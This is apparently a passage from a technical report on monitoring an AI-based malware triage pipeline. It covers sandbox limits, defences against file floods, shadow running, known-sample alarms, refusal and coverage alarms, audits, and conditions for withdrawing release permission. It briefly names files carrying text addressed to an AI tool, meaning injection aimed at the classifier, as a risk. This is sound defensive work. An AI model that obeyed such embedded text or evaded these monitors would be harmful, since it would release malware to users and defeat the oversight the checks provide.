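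The 90% is only an example, and the checks can't settle every file. Clear malicious behaviour in the sandbox justifies blocking a file, but an uneventful run doesn't justify releasing it, because malware may detect the sandbox and wait. In MARS, adding sandbox evidence for 20 selected files had mixed results. With one pass over the claims, the number of malicious Windows files flagged rose from 5 to all 7, while the number of malicious Linux files flagged fell from 6 to 5 out of 7.

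Grouping near-identical files would also make a flood less effective. An analyst could review one file and block the whole group, but shouldn't release a group after reviewing only one file, because the small difference between two files may be the malicious part. A separate queue for each source would stop one sender from delaying everyone else's files. These measures are based on practitioners' judgement, and there appears to be no study of them under a deliberate flood.

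### Checks after deployment

There is evidence for several of the problems that monitoring is meant to catch, but little for how well the monitoring works.

| Check | Basis |
|---|---|
| Shadow running beside the existing process | Judgement |
| Known test samples at regular intervals | Evidence that verdicts change between runs; judgement on how many samples to use |
| Alarms on refusals and coverage | Evidence that refusals and oversized inputs stop analysis; judgement on where to set the alarm |
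| Audits of released files | Evidence from security alerts that precision can drop within a week; judgement on which files to audit |
| Conditions for withdrawing permission | Judgement |

In shadow running, the pipeline classifies live files and logs its verdicts while the existing process still makes every decision. The team can see the pipeline's errors on its own files before those errors do any damage. At 100 malicious files a day, collecting the 9,000 needed to support release would take 90 days, and longer if many of them belong to the same families. The team also learns little about attacks on the new pipeline, because malware authors have less reason to adapt to it before its verdicts take effect.

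The daily run of known samples needs an alarm that allows for ordinary variation. When Choi repeated 1,759 direct verdicts on malware with identical evidence, 91.8% of the labels were the same, and 98.0% agreed on whether to flag the sample. Chance or unannounced model updates could explain the differences. Suppose a team inserts 50 known malicious samples a day and normally detects 95% of them. An alarm set at seven or more misses would go off by chance on about 1% of days. If detection fell to 80%, the alarm would go off on the first day about 90% of the time. The test samples must go through the whole pipeline, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching users.

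A pipeline should have alarms on refusals and coverage for each file type and source, as well as for the total. If 50 non-answers a day are normal, a rise to 100 is obvious, but ten refused files from one sender could easily go unnoticed in the total. With alarms by file type, the 11 oversized files in MARS would have stood out as a cluster of Linux failures.

Random audits give less assurance than they seem to. If a team reviews 20 released files a day for a month and finds no malware in the 600, the true share could still be as high as 0.5%. For a pipeline that releases 9,000 files a day, that is 45 malicious files a day. The team can also review riskier releases, such as large files, files with low coverage and files containing text addressed to an AI tool. It can scan released files again a few weeks later, when antivirus companies have had time to recognise new malware. The random sample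 must stay separate from these checks because only it gives an unbiased estimate.

Before deployment, when nobody has an incident to excuse, the team should write down the conditions for withdrawing permission. Reasonable conditions are an unannounced model change, a missed target on the known samples, an unexplained rise in non-answers, or a confirmed release of malware beyond the agreed rate. Providers can also force the decision by withdrawing a model, as happened with two models during Choi's work.

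A pipeline that loses permission to release files could still order the queue or explain files to analysts, but the team would need another way to handle the files the pipeline used to release. Reviewing 9,000 files a day at 20 minutes each would take 3,000 analyst hours daily, so the team can withdraw the permission only if it has kept the older process working.
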